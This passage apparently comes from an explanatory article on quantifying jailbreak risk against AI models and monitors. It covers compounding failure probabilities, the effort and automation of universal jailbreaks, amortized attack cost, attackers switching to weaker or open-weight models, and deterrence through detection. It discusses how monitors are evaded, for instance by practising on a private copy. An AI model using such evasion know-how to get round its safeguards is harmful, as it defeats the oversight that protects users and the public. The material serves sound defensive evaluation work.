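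They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every request is sent once. If request *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With equal probabilities, this is the formula for repeated attempts. The total risk can be high even if no single request works often.

The same approach might work for a monitor if we replace the probability of compliance with the probability that the monitor misses a harmful item. But like the rule of three, the forecast holds only if future requests come from the same source as the test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model instead. The forecast can't account for a new kind of attack, which may abruptly raise the success rate from near zero to near one.

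### Whose effort, and for how long?

The effort an attack takes depends on who the attacker is. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. In FAR.AI's test, expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used only one expert, and another might have done better or worse. A report of "seven hours" should state who did the work, what tools they had and how many others tried.

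Automation can quickly make such a figure obsolete. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program searches for jailbreaks, the cost depends on computing prices and the number of queries, and an estimate in expert hours may be far too high. Testers therefore need to repeat the measurement with current tools even if the monitor hasn't changed.

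The effort may also be a one-time cost. If *F* is the cost of finding a method, *u* the cost of using it and *N* the number of times anyone uses it before it stops working, then

cost per attack = *F*/*N* + *u*

Seven hours of work shared among 1,000 attacks comes to about 25 seconds each. The effort per attack therefore depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks the method. If that takes a day, attackers have to find a new method every day, but if it takes a year, the original seven hours hardly count. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, which reduces *N*, the number of attacks that share the work. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once users have downloaded it, so a working method stays useful for as long as people keep the model.

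FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so the cost of getting dangerous information depends on the weakest model that can supply it. By its figures, that cost was $58, not $14,000. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to misuse a particular company's agent, because breaking into another company's system wouldn't help.

### Deterrence and delay

Effort is still worth measuring because most attackers have limits. Suppose 90% of attackers give up after one attempt, 9% after 20 and 1% after 1,000. If the monitor detects 95% of attempts, retries carry no penalty and attempts are independent, about 11% of these attackers succeed. If they could all retry without limit, the figure would be 100%. The estimate depends on knowing how persistent attackers are, though, and the most persistent 1% may do most of the harm. Making attacks harder also deters people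 for whom the gain isn't worth the effort, just as a higher chance of a penalty does in an inspection game.

Failed attempts give the operator information too. At 95% detection, an attacker sets off 19 alarms on average before the first success. An operator who investigates them has many chances to step in before an attack succeeds. This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the monitor, so the most useful effort for the operator to count is the effort that attackers have to make against the deployed monitor.

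Delaying an attack can be useful even if it is certain to succeed eventually. Biggio and colleagues argue that when designers anticipate attacks, they slow each round of their contest with attackers, which keeps a system secure for longer with less human intervention. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

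The length of that period depends partly on the safeguards, but it ends once a less protected model can do the same thing, however many hours it takes to break the best-protected one. The Institute cites estimates from late 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind the leading ones, and users can remove or switch off many of the open models' protections.
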